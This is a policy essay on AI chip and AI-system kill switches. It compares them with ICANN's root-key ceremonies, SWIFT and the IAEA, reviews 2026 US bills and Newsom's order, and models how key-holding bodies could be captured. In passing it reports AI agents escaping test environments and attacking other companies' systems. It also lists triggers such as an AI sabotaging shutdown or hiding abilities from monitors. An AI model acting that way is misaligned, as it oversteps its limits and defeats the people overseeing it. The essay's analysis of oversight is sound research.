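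ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused Ukraine's request on 2 March. He wrote that ICANN had no power to impose sanctions and that its work on national domains consisted mostly of checking requests from inside the country concerned. He added that its policies gave it no right to disconnect one country at another's request. He warned that a unilateral change would do "devastating and permanent" damage to trust in the system. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* quotes the letter at length, along with statements from RIPE NCC and the Internet Society, a non-profit group, that took the same position.

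Another ICANN executive told community leaders that ICANN "cannot take unilateral action against a country" (Olive, 2022, *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine*). ICANN's rules do prevent such action, but ICANN and Verisign together had the technical ability to delete .ru from the list, which would have made Russian sites hard to reach from abroad within days.

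The effect inside Russia would have been smaller, because a 2019 law had ordered a national substitute for the domain name system. An article in CircleID (2022) argued that isolating Russians from independent information would have helped Putin. It also called the request an invitation to "institutional suicide", since governments and companies had accepted ICANN on the understanding that it would follow agreed procedures and stay out of wars. Revoking Russia's domains would have been a poor response, even though Fedorov had a strong moral case against the Russian government.

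Although ICANN refused, several companies that sell domain names, including GoDaddy and Namecheap, restricted their Russian business. The domain-industry journalist Kevin Murphy (2022) reported that 36 technology policy specialists, some of them current or former ICANN directors, proposed a shared list of sanctioned domains and addresses. Each network operator could then have decided whether to block them, and ICANN's master list would have stayed complete.

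ICANN also had an easier decision than SWIFT had in 2018, because Ukraine could not punish it for refusing. The United States could have punished it, but there is no sign that it backed Ukraine's request. American courts also have authority over ICANN. In 2016 a US appeals court declined to give victims of terrorism control of Iran's .ir domain, partly because the transfer would have harmed others who depended on the system. Nobody knows whether ICANN would still refuse if the US government threatened it directly.

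### How several countries guard the root key

Attackers can forge the answers a computer receives when it looks up a domain. To prevent this, each level of the domain system can sign the information for the level below, and the signatures lead back to one root key. Software around the world stores the public half of that key. Anyone who stole the secret half could produce a false master list that the software would accept.

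ICANN keeps the secret half of the root key at two sites in the United States, inside devices that never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering (APNIC, *Signing the root in public*, 2025). Verisign signs the master list with a separate working key. A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign sends ICANN the public keys for the next calendar quarter (CircleID, 2023), and ICANN signs them with the root key at the ceremony.

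Activating the device takes three of seven smart cards, according to Stackscale, a hosting company. The cards are kept in deposit boxes at the site, and opening each box takes one key from ICANN's staff and another from a volunteer called a crypto officer. Outside auditors attend, and ICANN broadcasts the ceremony live. The recording from February 2025 is still public on IANA's page for *Root KSK Ceremony 56* (2025).

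IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 crypto officers, seven for each site, from 13 countries that include Chile, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe. Seven other people, including one from China, hold shares of a recovery key. A Russian served as a crypto officer from 2010 until 2023, remaining in the post after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. People with direct ties to ICANN or Verisign cannot serve.

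These arrangements protect well against theft and secret misuse, because ICANN's staff would need the help of three outsiders and would also have to deceive the auditors. They protect less well against the American government, because both sites and all the smart cards are in the United States. The officers take home only the keys to the boxes that hold the cards, and a locksmith can open the boxes without those keys.

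The ceremonies would not protect Russia's domains, because the officers would have no vote if ICANN and Verisign deleted .ru. The officers help approve Verisign's working key for the coming months, and Verisign then uses that key to sign whatever the master list contains.

The officers could in theory stop the signing, but five of the seven at one site would have to refuse, and ICANN could then use the other site. In Buterin's proposal, by contrast, a single refusal stops the chips. The root key's designers wanted the system to keep running through accidents. In February 2020 a safe at the California site failed to open, which delayed the ceremony by four days. That April, early in the pandemic, ICANN had nine months' worth of keys signed at once in case nobody could travel.

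Internet users noticed neither problem because the existing signatures were still valid for weeks. Chips that needed a new signature every week might have stopped working because of the broken safe. Longer-lasting signatures would prevent that, but if the key-holders gave permission nine months in advance, they could not stop a dangerous project during that time.

### Which of the two do AI chips resemble?

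Chips are closer to SWIFT than to ICANN, because a few governments have legal authority over the most important companies. These include TSMC in Taiwan, Nvidia in the United States, which designs most of the advanced AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. An international key-holder would depend on these companies to build the lock correctly and install the right public keys. The United States could put pressure on all of them, as it did on SWIFT, even if the key-holder's charter guaranteed equal votes.

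A government that fears its chips being shut off would also have more reason to look for a substitute than Russia had in 2014, because a bank without SWIFT can still send instructions another way, while a locked chip doesn't work at all without a signature. Chinese officials already suspect that American chips contain hidden switches, and the Russian example suggests that China would act before a first shutdown.

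A substitute for advanced chips is much harder to build than a substitute for SWIFT. Russia set up its own messaging system, SPFS, in a few years, while advanced chip factories take vast sums and many years of experience. But SPFS has stayed small mainly because a messaging system is worth little until other countries' banks join it, whereas a Chinese AI chip is useful to China even if nobody else buys one. SWIFT's success in keeping its members is therefore weak evidence that countries would stay with locked chips, except perhaps those with no hope of making their own.

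ICANN's example is harder to copy. ICANN kept the trust of rival governments by declining to punish any of them, but a kill switch that nobody would ever use has no purpose. An all-or-nothing lock comes closest to ICANN's model. Its key-holders could promise, as ICANN does, never to act against one country, and the promise would be believable because the lock would give them no way to break it. They would still have to decide when to stop everyone, which ICANN's crypto officers never have to do.

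## Reactions to chip and AI kill switches: China in 2025, the United States and Britain in 2026

In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about a suspected remote shutdown function in one of its chips. They published no evidence that the function existed, yet Chinese companies bought very few of the chips afterwards. In 2026 American politicians proposed kill switches for American AI systems, and these were still proposals in mid-November. Britain's government rejected the idea.

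### The suspected switch in Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers and made it weaker than its best chips to comply with American export rules. The US government blocked sales anyway in April 2025, then agreed in July to allow them again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors", or hidden ways for an outsider to access or control the chip.

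The regulator's notice gave two grounds: American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Neither shows that the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely, because Nvidia could have developed the technology without building it into that chip. The regulator published no test of the H20.

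Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. A company hiding a switch would say the same, but the public evidence supports Nvidia's denial. Ansari's review found no working prototype of a hardware off-switch as late as April 2026. Published research would not reveal a secret switch, but Nvidia would have risked its whole foreign business by hiding one.

On 5 August Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that the company's chips have kill switches and argued that no chip ever should. His post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, warned that a built-in control gives hackers and hostile governments a single point to attack. He distinguished kill switches from features that owners choose to turn on, such as those for finding a lost phone.

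Reber's main example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the American government promoted in 1993. It let officials decode conversations using a key split between two federal agencies. A researcher soon found a way for users to evade this access, and the project failed. Splitting the key made it harder for one agency to misuse it, but did little to reassure foreign buyers because both agencies belonged to the same government.

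Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to make this argument, but the security risk is real, because anyone who stole a key that stops every chip could do enormous damage. The argument is strongest against a hidden switch that one party controls. It is weaker against a lock that buyers know about, can inspect, and help control, though Reber rejected that too.

### The Chip Security Act and Chinese purchases

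The calls from American lawmakers that alarmed Beijing included the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. A bipartisan group introduced a version in the House of Representatives. The bill would have required exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, and exporters to report chips that were diverted. It would also have required officials to study further security mechanisms, though it did not mandate a remote off-switch. Bill Foster, one of its House supporters, had also said he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

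Neither chamber of Congress had passed the bill when China's regulator summoned Nvidia, so the regulator was reacting to what Congress might require. The location checks that Nvidia announced in November 2026 cover part of what the bill would have required.

The regulator did not ban the H20 in July 2025, but in August Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid it, especially for government work. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, when they were less than a thousandth of the company's revenue.

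Fear of a kill switch does not account for all of that fall. China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had offended officials in Beijing by saying the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In September the regulator reportedly told companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, which suggests its aims went beyond the H20. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors.

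The dispute is good evidence that China would object to a switch controlled by the United States, but weaker evidence of how much it would give up to avoid one. China had little to lose by objecting, because the chip was second-rate and it had domestic suppliers to promote. The dispute is also weak evidence of how China would respond to a lock that it helped to design and could veto.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

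The American proposals of 2026 concern AI systems more than chips and followed a series of accidents. In July, OpenAI confirmed that several of its models had attacked the data pipelines of Hugging Face, another AI company, during internal testing, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Days later, on 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives.

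This bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. The Secretary would act through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their consent or a judge's approval.

The bill covers companies that offer AI systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. Each system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The Secretary would revise these definitions every year, which would help keep the cost threshold current and would also let the Secretary, who gives the shutdown orders, decide which companies are subject to them.

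Any of four kinds of incident could trigger an order:

- the sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- the system's concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

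The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the power covers systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill goes much further, because only one of its four triggers requires any damage. An AI agent that changed a safety setting without permission could qualify even if nothing went wrong. That is sensible if the purpose is to catch a dangerous system early, but it leaves a great deal to the Secretary's judgement. The bill's main restraint is that the response must be proportionate to the incident.

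The triggers may also miss the kind of accident that made the bill topical. They exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. A lawyer could argue that a test stops being structured once the system reaches another company's computers. But a model that its developer has never offered to customers may fall outside the bill altogether, because the definition of a covered company refers to technology the company makes available to others. The draft is dated 13 July, so Lieu's staff had probably written it before OpenAI confirmed the attack.

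The listed powers mostly concern finished models. A company must be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. This range of measures is closer to Euratom's range of penalties than to Buterin's lock. But the bill does not clearly give the Secretary power to halt a training run, the main target of both Buterin's proposal and the MIRI draft.

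### Appeals, fines and a single decision-maker

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Asking the Secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order, whereas an appeal against a Euratom penalty automatically suspends the penalty.

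That is the better rule for an emergency power. Advanced Nuclear Fuels cooperated while its case was pending, but an AI company might use a suspension to keep a dangerous system running. Under this rule, though, a company that has done nothing wrong could lose a week's business before the Secretary replied. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and offers no compensation for a mistaken one.

Under the bill, the company carries out the order itself, confirms that it has done so, and then faces an audit. The Secretary has no switch to use if the company refuses, but can fine it up to $20 million a day after a hearing. If a system earned more than $7.3 billion a year, even the maximum fine would be less than the revenue its owner would lose by obeying. A system that earned $10 billion a year, for example, would bring in about $27 million a day. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General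 to sue. A court order would be harder to ignore than a fine, but getting one would take time.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch even when it is trivial to build, because a shutdown loses them business and helps their competitors. A government order partly solves this by taking the decision away from the company, and a chip lock would also prevent the company from disobeying.

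Giving the decision to one official also makes mistakes more likely. With the invented error rates used earlier for Buterin's three bodies, a single decision-maker would order a wrongful stop in 2% of years and fail to act in 20% of emergencies. Requiring two of three to agree on a stop would reduce those figures to 0.12% and 10.4%. Congress could therefore reduce both kinds of mistake by giving votes to the two officials whom the Secretary only has to consult. The improvement would be smaller in practice because all three answer to the same president.

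### The Senate bill and California's order

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act in September, apparently Senate bill 5417. It would require AI companies to build an emergency shutdown button for superintelligent models, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance the bill, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported on 17 September.

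Paul objected that Congress could kill innovation by rushing to act before it understood the technology. His objection did not depend on who would control the switch. The Senate could still take up the bill in the ordinary way, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had already reported that senators expected no movement on it, on Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, or on a safety bill from Josh Hawley.

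The November elections were part of the reason. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the chance of action before then as essentially gone. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers divided even within their own parties.

*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) reports that on 24 September Representative Tom Kean introduced a House bill with the same name as Kennedy's. Lieu and Moran's bill was in committee in mid-September. Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

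California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September that gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend how the law could require a kill switch, outside evaluation of AI models and independent checks on companies' safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Newsom also wanted companies to report more kinds of incident, including loss of control. In 2024 he had vetoed a bill containing some of the same ideas. He changed his position after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked other companies' systems.

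The order gives nobody the power to stop an AI system. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that it does not yet require a shutoff, so it sets no conditions for triggering one and no way to appeal. Five days later, Newsom named four experts to advise on the recommendations. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) calls a mandatory shutoff a proposal "under consideration". Newsom had raised the possibility of a special session of the legislature, which would have to pass any new law.

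### Britain's refusal

Britain's government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026), which reported the decision on the 14th, takes its title from a quotation that continues "created in the US". The quotation expresses the most obvious objection to a purely British switch. British officials could turn off data centres in Britain, but the most capable models come mainly from American companies that run them elsewhere.

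This is a good argument against relying on a national switch, but a weaker argument against having one. A British switch could still stop a dangerous system running on British computers and let the government respond to an incident at home without asking Washington. It could not stop an American training run. Buterin, and Scher and colleagues, want international control for the same reason. The British case also shows why a middling AI power might hesitate, since it would be stopping its own industry while the systems it feared continued abroad.

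An American kill switch would also affect Britain. McEachran warns that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and advises organisations to plan for losing access to AI tools. A British company that depended on an American model would lose it when the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered a shutdown, even if the British government objected.

### Several places to stop an AI system

The phrase "kill switch" suggests a single device, and some of the political disagreement comes from people imagining different ones. On 12 November the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and three colleagues. The paper describes several levels at which somebody could interrupt an AI system, from the electricity and chips to the software and networks through which it acts. Each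 level has an "intervention owner", the organisation technically able to carry out a shutdown, which need not be the company that developed the model.

Each level also allows narrow or broad action. The table puts some of CSET's examples beside the House bill and Buterin's lock.

| Where the stop happens | Who can carry it out | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI service | The company offering the model | Suspend one account | Cut off every user |
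| Network | Network operators | Block one internet address | Cut connections between many addresses |
| Data centre | The operator of the site | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole site |
| Chips with Buterin's lock | Any of the three signing bodies | None | Stop every locked chip |

Broad action is more likely to stop a system whose location nobody knows, but it does more collateral damage. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a criminal misusing a commercial model needs a different response from an agent that has escaped without its developer noticing. Blocking an address or an account may be enough to stop the criminal, while stopping the escaped agent may require several organisations to act together.

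Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary can give orders only to the company responsible for the AI system. This leaves a gap if an agent has copied itself to rented computers. Its developer might have nothing left to switch off, and stopping it would fall to the cloud company and the network operators. The bill gives the Secretary no emergency power over them unless they also qualify as AI companies.

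Before giving an order, officials would need to know where the incident was coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controlled that measure and how to confirm that it had worked. Feldgoise and colleagues treat having this information as a condition for using any kill switch, which means that every kill switch depends on verification.

Vermeer made much the same distinction to Hall, saying that stopping a system on known servers can be as simple as unplugging a cable, while stopping one worldwide would be almost impossible. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested chips that stop unless a message from "the authorities" arrives every minute. Such a switch would work about 10,000 times faster than Buterin's weekly signatures, but any interruption to the messages of more than a minute would also stop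 the chips.

### Who decides, and when

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier discussed the same proposals in an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026). They argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. They cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. Such public alarm may help a bill pass, but it doesn't settle any of these three questions.

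The criticism fits California's order, which leaves all of them to later recommendations. It is a little harsh on the AI Kill Switch Act, which names an official and lists the triggers. The bill is vaguest about when a shutdown is justified. The Secretary can issue an order over either a concealed ability or a disaster that kills ten people, and must decide what response is proportionate, probably with incomplete information and while the company insists that the problem is under control.

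An international body would face the same questions with fewer means of settling them. The United States has an elected Congress that can change the law, courts that can overrule the Secretary, and a government that can compel companies to obey. Its politicians still had not agreed on a switch four months after the Hugging Face attack. Some of that delay came from the election calendar and from opposition to regulating AI at all, so it does not prove that the question of who decides cannot be settled. But governments negotiating over one another's chips would have to settle it before they signed anything.

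For customers abroad, a domestic kill switch is also a switch under foreign control. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that received an order would have to notify users as far as practicable, but only the company could use the bill's appeal procedure. A hospital in Manchester that lost its AI system could not appeal under the bill, and neither could the British government.

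## Whether the power to disable makes capture more likely

A government or company that cannot appeal a shutdown has a reason to seek influence over whoever orders it. That influence should be worth more when the order takes effect immediately. Research on the Security Council and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) shows that powerful states do more for the countries that vote on important decisions. But states have also tried to steer the IAEA, which can only report, so a body can be worth capturing even without the power to disable chips.

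### What control is worth

Controlling an institution is worth roughly what the captor would gain from the outcome it wants, multiplied by how much control raises the chance of that outcome.

Suppose a government would gain $10 billion if a rival's AI project stopped. An honest verification body would find against the project 10% of the time and a captured one 90% of the time, so capturing the body would raise the chance of an adverse finding by 80 percentage points.

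If the body can only report, others have to act on its findings. Suppose its board refers half of cases to the Security Council, the Council responds to one in five of those, and the resulting sanctions stop the project half the time. A finding then stops the project in 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%, of cases, and control of the body is worth $10 billion × 0.8 × 0.05, or $400 million. If the body instead holds a key, and its orders work 90% of the time, control is worth $10 billion × 0.8 × 0.9, or $7.2 billion.

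These numbers are invented, and the key-holder is worth 18 times as much only because, in the example, a finding so rarely stops the project. If a finding stopped it 30% of the time, the key-holder would be worth three times as much. Iran's history fits the example's lower rate better, since Iran kept enriching uranium through four rounds of sanctions.

The power to disable chips gives governments more reason to capture the body that holds it, but capture becomes more likely only if protection doesn't increase enough to offset this. If it cost $300 million to corrupt the inspectorate and $8 billion to corrupt the key-holder, a government would go after the inspectorate and leave the key-holder alone. Other governments would also have more reason to guard a key-holder, since they would suffer if it were captured.

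### What the captor wants done

Someone who captures the body may want to prevent a stop rather than force one. Suppose an honest body would find against a real violator 90% of the time. If the body can only report, the violator has a 4.5% chance of being stopped, so it gains very little by silencing the inspectors, and it can still rely on an ally's veto later. If the body holds a key to the kill switch, the chance is 81% and there is no later veto. Everyone who would have lobbied the board, the Council and national governments now has to lobby the body itself.

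The other two purposes are sparing oneself from a stop that hits others, and extorting concessions by threatening one.

| Purpose | Body that only reports | All-or-nothing shutdown | Targeted shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force a stop | Worth little, because later stages may not act | Worth something to a captor with few chips of its own | Worth a lot |
| Prevent a stop | Worth little, because a veto may block the penalty anyway | Worth a lot only when a global stop is likely | Worth a lot |
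| Spare oneself | Possible by softening a report | Nearly impossible without unlocked chips | Worth a lot |
| Extort others | A weak threat | A strong threat, against everyone at once | A strong threat, against one victim at a time |

An all-or-nothing lock makes sabotage much less attractive. If the government in the example would lose $8 billion by stopping its own data centres, its net gain from a shutdown is $2 billion, and control of the key-holder is worth $1.44 billion. If it would lose more than about $9.4 billion, it would do better to capture the inspectorate than the key-holder.

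If chips need signatures to keep running, the signature threshold also affects who benefits from capturing key-holders. A high threshold helps saboteurs and extortionists, because only a few refusals will stop the chips. A low one helps violators, who need only a few signatures to keep theirs running. With nine key-holders, the number a captor needs to force a stop and the number it needs to prevent one add up to ten whatever the threshold, so designers can make both kinds of capture harder only by adding more holders.

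### Aid for members of the Security Council

The ten Security Council members without permanent seats serve two-year terms. Researchers can use these terms to measure what influence over a powerful body is worth, because a country's vote becomes valuable when its term starts and stops being valuable when it ends.

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares American aid to developing countries while they were on the Council with aid to the same countries at other times, from 1946 to 2001. After adjustment for worldwide changes from year to year and for regional trends, aid was 59% higher during membership, an increase of about $16 million a year for a typical country.

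The extra aid depended on how much the Council mattered. Kuziemko and Werker ranked the years by the number of *New York Times* articles that mentioned the Council. Members' American aid rose by almost 170% in the third of years with the most coverage, and by essentially nothing in the third with the least. The larger estimate fell to about 110% when the researchers also controlled for income per person, which reduced their sample.

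Aid rose in the year of a country's election, not before, and returned almost to its old level once the country left. This timing counts against two other possible explanations, that a seat merely draws attention to a poor country's needs or that countries win seats when they are becoming more prominent anyway. Members can't serve consecutive terms, so they don't choose when to leave. They also can't predict years in advance whether a war will break out during their term.

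Aid from UN agencies followed a similar pattern, though only in the busiest years, when it rose by about 53%. The clearest increase came from UNICEF, the UN children's fund, which had always had an American director.

*Foreign aid funnel?* describes a tougher test of later research on the same subject. The researchers gave countries plausible but false membership dates and checked how often these produced as strong a link with aid as the real dates did. The test largely confirmed the earlier findings.

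Governments also seem to spend money to get onto the Council. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) covers every election since 1960 and concludes that states giving more aid are more likely to win seats. But the countries voting for them may partly be rewarding good conduct rather than selling their votes.

### Loans from the IMF

The IMF lends to governments that are short of foreign currency, usually on condition that they change their economic policies. A country's votes in the IMF depend on the size of its economy, and in 2008 the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain held nearly 40% of the votes. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2008), in *Global Horse Trading*, asked whether these five governments used IMF loans to win favour with temporary members of the UN Security Council.

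The study covered 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. Countries on the Council had an IMF programme 34% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Comparing each country with itself at other times reduced the difference to about four percentage points. It was largest among poorer countries and absent among rich ones.

Council members also got easier terms. In 206 loan agreements from 1997 to 2003, they had to meet an average of 17 conditions, compared with 21 for other borrowers. After statistical controls, the difference was about three conditions. Dreher and his co-authors called this result preliminary because few of the borrowers were on the Council. The size of the loans did not differ.

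Two of their cases are Gabon and Tanzania, which each received their first IMF programme in the year they first joined the Council. An IMF spokesman dismissed such cases as anecdotal and blamed the oil crisis for Tanzania's loan. That is a fair objection to any single case but not to a pattern across half a century.

Neither study proves that the money changed votes, because nobody can observe how a country would have voted without it. Aid certainly didn't buy Yemen's vote in 1990, when Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq and the United States cut off all $70 million of Yemen's aid. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2018), in *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, come closer to proof by using the votes themselves. They found that close American allies that voted with the United States received more American aid, that less friendly countries that did so received IMF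 loans, and that members that voted against the United States received neither.

These results support one half of the capture model, since the same seats under the same rules attracted more money when more was at stake. They fit the other half badly, because it predicts that a vote is worth next to nothing if it almost never decides the result. By one standard measure, each elected member has less than 0.2% of the Council's voting power for that reason, yet the United States seems to have paid for these members' votes. Dreher and colleagues suggest that governments want spare votes as insurance, and that a nearly unanimous Council makes a war or sanctions easier to justify at home. A body's approval can therefore be worth buying even if it changes nothing directly, which makes reporting bodies more tempting targets than the model predicts.

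### Control without a majority of votes

In *Controlling Institutions*, the political scientist Randall Stone argues that powerful states often run international organisations through informal channels, such as a private call to the head of the staff. According to PONARS Eurasia, he said at an event for the book that the United States had 17% of the votes in the IMF but "runs the show".

Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, describes an unwritten bargain between weaker and more powerful states. Weaker states get more formal votes than their size would justify, and those votes settle most ordinary business. In return, they let the leading powers take temporary control when those powers' interests are strongly affected. They accept this because a powerful state could otherwise leave, which would make the organisation less valuable to everyone. Legitimacy limits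 how often the powerful states can intervene. If they do so too often, the other members stop trusting the organisation, as Stone thinks many developing countries have stopped trusting the IMF.

This bargain would work badly for a key-holder. The IMF makes routine loans every year, so small countries benefit from their votes most of the time. A kill switch would require almost no routine decisions, and its most important ones would come in emergencies, when the United States or China would care most about the result and expect the others to give way. Equal votes on paper would offer little protection, as SWIFT's treatment of Iranian banks in 2018 suggests.

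Companies can influence an organisation too. Park and Stone found in *Lobbying for Conditionality* that when American financial firms lobbied their own government narrowly on banking issues, IMF programmes tended to contain more financial conditions. This is a correlation, but an AI company that wanted a competitor's chips switched off would have an obvious reason to lobby its government in the same way.

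### Steering the IAEA

In 2009 the IAEA's members chose Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, as their next Director General. About six weeks before he took office, the American ambassador, Glyn Davies, described their talks in a confidential cable to Washington, *IAEA: Amano Ready for Prime Time* (2009), which WikiLeaks later obtained. Davies wrote that Amano had called himself "solidly in the U.S. court" on every key strategic decision, including senior appointments and Iran. Amano also said he would have to make concessions to developing countries, which rightly expected him to be independent.

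The conversations also covered Amano's plan to keep the existing head of safeguards and his wish for "a reliable person from a reliable country" to run nuclear safety and security. He had asked the head of safeguards whether the agency should change how it wrote its reports on Iran and Syria. In another cable, reprinted in *US embassy cables* (2013), American diplomats called finding a good candidate for the safety and security post a "top U.S. priority".

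So the United States put real effort into an agency with no power to switch anything off. The cables are weaker evidence that the effort succeeded, because Davies had an interest in telling Washington that his diplomacy was working, and Amano in pleasing the agency's largest contributor. John Large, a nuclear consultant quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks cable portrays IAEA chief as 'in US court' on Iran*, suspected that Amano might have said the same to other governments. Large also thought that too many people scrutinised inspections for a Director General to bias them. That is convincing for uranium measurements, but less so for decisions about which site to visit next or how sharply to word a report.

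Iran accuses the agency of something worse, colluding with Israel. In July 2025 an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament claimed that Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists and that inspectors had spied on nuclear plants, according to Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025). Iran has also published documents that it says came from Israel and show the agency secretly passing on Iran's confidential letters (Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*). It dismisses the agency's findings about undeclared sites as the product of "fabricated Israeli intelligence" (Ynet's *Iran denies IAEA claims of undeclared nuclear activity, blames Israel for ‘sabotage’*).

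Grossi called the claim that his agency had helped Israel choose its targets "lies", according to The Jerusalem Post. He pointed out that the bombed sites were already publicly known. That is a good answer about the sites, but it doesn't address the scientists' names. Israeli officials found the accusation ironic, because much of the agency's information about Iran came from archives that Israeli agents had stolen in 2018. A government that supplies intelligence can influence where inspectors look, even if the intelligence is accurate.

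Grossi, in turn, said in June 2025 that the agency had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed its confidential documents some years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). If so, Iran had penetrated the agency that was inspecting it. What inspectors know is useful to both sides even when the agency has no enforcement powers. UNSCOM attracted American spies for much the same reason.

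Grossi's candidacy for UN Secretary-General creates another opening for capture. To win, he needs nine votes in the Security Council and no veto. He therefore wants the support of the United States, Britain and France, which pressed for the report on Iran, and of Russia and China, which opposed it. VnExpress' *Tham vọng lãnh đạo Liên Hợp Quốc của người đứng đầu* (2026) relays a report that Beijing considers him too close to Washington. Leaked results of the Council's informal poll on 30 November put him behind three other candidates, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). There is no evidence that his candidacy has changed a report, and because the permanent members are so divided, it is hard to say which way it would push him. A key-holder could avoid the problem by barring its leaders from other international posts for several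 years.

### What the remedies cost

Dividing the key among several holders helps most when they are expensive to influence, but the aid studies suggest that some governments can be bought cheaply. In the busiest years, Council members received about $45 million in extra US aid. If five of nine key-holders were governments that would sell their votes for that much, control would cost $225 million, about 3% of its value in the earlier example. The price would surely rise with the stakes, and some would refuse as Yemen did. Still, adding small, poor countries to make a body more representative could also make it easier to buy. Dreher and colleagues similarly argue that when international bodies are reformed, new members change "the names of the players" but not the opportunity for backroom deals.

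Regular staff rotation breaks up long relationships between officials and the governments that court them. It also loses expertise, which matters if the staff must judge whether an AI system is dangerous. Each departure also gives outsiders a chance to gain influence. In 2009 American diplomats in Vienna worried about long-serving IAEA officials whose networks made them hard to supervise, and saw the change of leadership as their chance to reshape the agency. Rotating the member states does even less to prevent capture. The Security Council already rotates its elected members, and the extra aid they receive moves on to the countries that replace them.

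Published decisions make interference more embarrassing. Stone argues that court-like procedures resist informal pressure because judges have to justify their rulings with legal reasoning, whereas a chief executive with wide discretion is easier to influence privately. He also cites Morrison's finding that reforms at the World Bank reduced its favouritism towards developing countries on its board. But a key-holder might have to act on secret intelligence, or within hours. Publishing each member's vote would also let a government confirm that a member it had paid voted as agreed. It may be better to publish the reasons and the vote total but keep individual votes secret, although a member who voted badly would then escape blame.

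Automatic expiry limits the damage from a captured decision. Suppose a shutdown order lapses each week unless the holders renew it, and a captor has an 80% chance of winning each renewal vote. If the votes are independent, the order survives nine renewals about 13% of the time. But honest holders who renew a justified order 98% of the time would also let it lapse within nine renewals in about 17% of cases. Expiry does little against a captor who has lasting control or needs only a week's lead. If permission to run expires instead, as in Buterin's scheme, the deadline helps any signer who wants to extort a concession by refusing to sign.

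### How strong the case is

A targeted kill switch would quite likely attract more pressure than an inspectorate. There is good evidence that pressure rises with the stakes, and the power to stop a rival's data centres would be a very large stake. The case is weaker for an all-or-nothing lock, which would mostly attract extortion.

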